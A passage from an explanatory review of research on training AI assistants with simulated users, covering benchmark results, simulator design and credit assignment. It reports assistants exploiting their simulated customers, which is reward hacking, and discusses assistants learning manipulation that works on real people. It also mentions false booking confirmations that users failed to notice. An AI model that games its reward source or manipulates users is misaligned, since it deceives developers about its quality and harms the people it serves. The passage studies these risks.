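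The assistant trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. The researchers then tested it on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Its score on retail tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its training reward stayed high. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer instead, the score didn't fall. The assistant trained with the varied customer earned lower rewards, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook that of the assistant trained with the predictable customer.

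Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first assistant had learned to exploit its customer, perhaps with phrases that drew out extra hints. Reward curves alone can't show which habits it learned, and it may instead have practised so long with one kind of customer that it got worse at serving others. In either case, the training reward didn't show the decline, so a developer who kept training until the reward stopped rising would have released a worse assistant than the one from a few hundred steps earlier.

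The same problem affects the paper's main result, a success rate of 79.5% on τ²-bench, close to GPT-5's 80.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer when Zeng and colleagues trained and tested their assistant, but GPT-4.1 played the customer when GPT-5 was tested. A large hidden decline is less likely because the researchers trained this assistant with the varied customer. Testing both assistants with GPT-4.1 would still have been a fairer comparison, though none of these experiments included human customers.

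### Which simulated users produce better assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user in training makes a difference to real users. They trained copies of one small assistant (3 billion parameters) on four different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Two language models scored each conversation, and the scores were used as the reward. The scoring models were given the simulated user's goal, which the assistant had to find out.

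Three of the simulated users were a larger language model instructed to act like a person. The simplest received only a goal. The second opened with a message that a real person had written, and the third received a persona, such as someone impatient. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models.

The table compares each trained assistant with the original. WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and other language models graded the assistants' responses with checklists. The held-out simulator was a second fine-tuned model based on later conversations, and no assistant had trained with it. The original assistant scored 61.1 out of 100 with this simulator.

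| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original on WildBench | Score with the held-out simulator | Wins against the original with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, goal only | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 59.9% | 74.7 | not tested |
| Role-play, persona | 61.3% | 76.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

For the last column, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn for at least five turns. They showed no detectable preference between the original assistant and the one trained with the simplest role-player. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original, and chose it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

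These results are good evidence that training on simulated users can help real people, but they come from writing tasks and a small assistant. People also never tried the assistant trained with personas, which did best of the role-play group on WildBench. The tests with people therefore show that fine-tuning beat the plainest kind of role-play, but only automated tests suggest that it also beats the better kinds.

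On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the simplest role-player by the widest margins in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where users' wishes matter a great deal. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Replacing the role-player's language model with newer and larger ones did not significantly improve results, but a larger fine-tuned user raised the win rate against the original from 68.4% to 75.0%. Evidently, a more capable language model makes a more useful simulated user only if it is fine-tuned on human data.

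Suh and colleagues point out that human data cannot fully keep a simulated user realistic as the assistant changes, because the data show how people reacted to older assistants. If training produces an unfamiliar way of persuading someone, the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond, and training will reward the assistant where that extrapolation is too favourable.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulated users to write replies that a judge model can't distinguish from a particular person's. This worked better than training them to match the person's actual reply, in both chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions. More human-sounding simulated users were associated with better assistants in Suh and colleagues' experiment, but Wang and colleagues' result is about the simulators, not assistants trained with them.

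### Adding variety

Zeng and colleagues made one simulated customer's wording less predictable. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) instead varies how simulated customers behave. One persona might answer only one question at a time, and another might be distracted or reluctant to share details. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program that creates the personas, keeping versions whose conversations resemble real ones and cover a wide range of human behaviour. In a blind test, annotators judged these customers human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real people (80.0%) and far more often than the standard simulated customer (46.5%).

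The researchers then fine-tuned two assistants on successful conversations, one with standard customers only and the other with a mixture of standard customers and personas. Thirty-six people had 239 conversations with the assistants. The mixture raised task success from 29.5% to 36.4% and reduced the share of conversations with unwanted actions from 18.6% to 10.2%.

The paper's 23% improvement in success is a relative figure. The absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points, and it's uncertain. If each assistant had about half the conversations, a simple 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 19. Chopra and colleagues also report that the odds of success doubled when they compared conversations about the same task, but the overall percentages imply odds only 1.4 times as high.

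The set-up may also have favoured the mixture by making people act more like the personas. To avoid giving participants a rigid script, the researchers revealed facts gradually and showed optional cards suggesting what to do next, including how to behave. The assistants also learned by imitating successful conversations, without reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about whether varied personas would hold up against training that could lead an assistant to find and exploit their weaknesses.

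In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Not Every User Says It All* that making simulated users more difficult doesn't necessarily help. They took a cooperative simulated user and replaced 20% or 40% of its sentences with a note that they were inaudible. The user didn't know which sentences the assistant had missed.

A 4-billion-parameter assistant trained on complete messages succeeded on 53.9% of τ²-bench's retail tasks when messages were complete and 41.2% when 40% of the sentences were missing. An assistant trained on incomplete messages succeeded on 47.1% and 39.2% under the same two conditions. Its success rate fell less only because it started lower. Mixing complete and incomplete messages in training, or gradually removing more sentences, did not reliably help either.

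On ToolWOZ, a benchmark of booking tasks, prompting the assistant to ask more questions made it ask five times as often when a sentence was missing, but its success rate changed by less than two points. The assistant had trouble recognising which missing detail mattered for the task.

Standard reinforcement learning makes this hard to learn because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. A useful question and a pointless repeated search both look good if the conversation eventually succeeds. Bao and colleagues had the assistant write down what the task needed, what was missing and what it had tried. Their method, STAGPO, then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation:

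$$\text{credit for a turn} = \text{credit for the conversation} + \frac{G-\bar G}{\sigma}$$

$G$ is the eventual reward, reduced for delay, $\bar G$ is its average over turns in that situation, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards for the task. The method also caps the second term. Suppose three conversations reach a point where the travel date is missing, with $G$ values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so with a spread of 0.5 the turns receive an extra 0.6, 0.4 and −1.0. If the assistant in the third conversation had repeated a failed search instead of asking for the date, training would discourage that specific choice.

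With 40% of sentences missing, STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%. Its advantage on τ²-bench was smaller. No people took part. Bao and colleagues also worked on an easier problem than the real one, because real users don't leave a note where they have left something out.

Variety among simulated partners helps most when it includes the differences that matter to users. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program that had trained with many different artificial partners in the game Overcooked. When a person wanted to cook only tomato soup, the program ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill, but none had preferred tomatoes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners that followed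 different conventions for working together. In a test with 25 people in one of the game's kitchens, people scored higher on average with this program than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

### Keeping a simulator back

Developers can also train an assistant with one simulated user and test it with others, much as the Robust Evaluation Matrix tests a teaching policy on several models of students. *LOGIGEN* used GPT-4.1 as the test customer and found a decline that did not appear with the simulated customer used in training.

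Phan and colleagues used nine held-out simulators to compare an assistant trained with their MIMESIS simulator to one trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. The assistant trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, even GPT-5.6, which is closely related to GPT-5.5. It averaged 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for the other assistant.

Phan and colleagues raised the average to 31.1 with a form of coaching. MIMESIS produces private thoughts along with each reply, and another model turns these into notes on how the assistant could have responded better. The notes give the assistant much more detailed feedback than a single reward, but they make it depend more on the simulator's account of what users think. If that account is wrong, better coaching could teach the mistake more effectively. The gains appeared with simulators that had not supplied the thoughts, which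 is reassuring, but Phan and colleagues did not include people in their comparison.

In Suh and colleagues' table, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points higher than the original when tested with the held-out simulator, but people saw no difference between the two. The held-out simulator correctly ranked this assistant below the one trained with the fine-tuned simulated user, but a developer relying on it would have wrongly concluded that training with the simplest role-player was worthwhile.

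Part of that 12-point gain may come from exploiting the judges, because the same two language models scored the conversations in training and in this test. On WildBench, which used different judges, the advantage was much smaller, with a win rate of 55.4%. Developers should therefore test assistants with judges and simulated users that were not used in training.

### Would a cognitive architecture be harder to exploit?

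The simulated people in these training experiments were language models or, in Overcooked, models that imitated recorded play. None was an ACT-R or IBL model. The general argument applies to those models too, because an assistant can learn to exploit the errors of any simulator that overrates some assistants. The errors may be easier or harder for an assistant to find, and for a developer to notice, depending on the type of simulator.

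An IBL user responds only to which outcomes it has seen, how recent and frequent they were, and how closely they resemble the present situation. Before training starts, a developer can list the ways to influence each of these, as in the advice example, though nobody could write such a list for a language model's habits. The developer can then forbid the assistant from choosing the order of tasks or concealing errors.

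The developer can also repeat the test with other values of decay, noise and temperature. If an assistant's advantage disappears when the temperature changes from 1 to 0.354, the advantage probably depends more on that setting than on how people behave. Data from other experiments can help narrow the range of plausible settings. For instance, *Cyber Security* replaced the human attackers and defenders in an earlier experiment, which used different payoffs, with IBL models to test whether the models' parameters still worked.

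But anyone inspecting a theory can easily miss what it leaves out. A standard IBL user never becomes annoyed or suspicious. An assistant could offer it ten trivial suggestions before every important one, and each success would make the next request more persuasive, whereas real people would probably mute the assistant. The Ultimatum Game agents learned whatever their responder would accept, including generous offers that people in a bad mood might not require. The designers of the adaptive security warnings could inspect their whole model of attackers, but it didn't prepare them for the many players who ignored the warnings.

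Training on a more accurate simulated person brings a different danger, because the assistant could learn manipulation that works on real people. A trick that exploits GPT-4.1's phrasing may not work on people, but one that exploits how human memory fades could work on almost everyone. Veksler and colleagues have shown that a cognitive model can give a program a modest advantage over live opponents. A more accurate simulated person is therefore safer to train on only if the reward measures what is good for the user. If the assistant is rewarded whenever the user accepts its advice, a better model would teach it to manipulate better. In the advice example, the developer could instead reward the assistant for all the points the user earns, including those the user would have earned alone. The assistant would then have no reason to persuade the user to take bad advice.

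### Checking with real people

Tests with people are the only direct way to find out whether an assistant has learned something useful, but satisfaction ratings are not enough. They would miss the false booking confirmations, because the user is happy until the day of the flight. In the τ-bench study with 451 people, participants likewise thought the assistant had succeeded in most of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. Researchers also need to check what actually happened, and sometimes ask the user again later.

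Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a study with 36 people has about a 48% chance of including no vulnerable users. A study with 283 people would include about six, too few to noticeably change the overall result. To detect such harm, developers would have to recruit vulnerable users deliberately, with suitable protection, or read conversations for signs that the assistant treats some people differently.

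A single test at the end of training can show that an assistant is no better than the original, but not whether an earlier version was better. In *LOGIGEN*, the best version with GPT-4.1 came well before the end of training. Small tests with people at several points during training could find such a version, and researchers could use the conversations to correct the simulator before training continues.

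People may also change their behaviour once they know how the system works. *Deep mechanism design*, which discusses using machine learning to design economic policies, warns that such policies may fail when people act strategically, and that people who know their behaviour will be used in training may try to influence the result. Some attackers in Veksler and colleagues' games seem to have learned what the defender expected and done the opposite. Users could similarly learn that refusing an assistant's first suggestion gets them a better one, so an assistant that passes a test at release may need to be tested again after people have used it for a few months.
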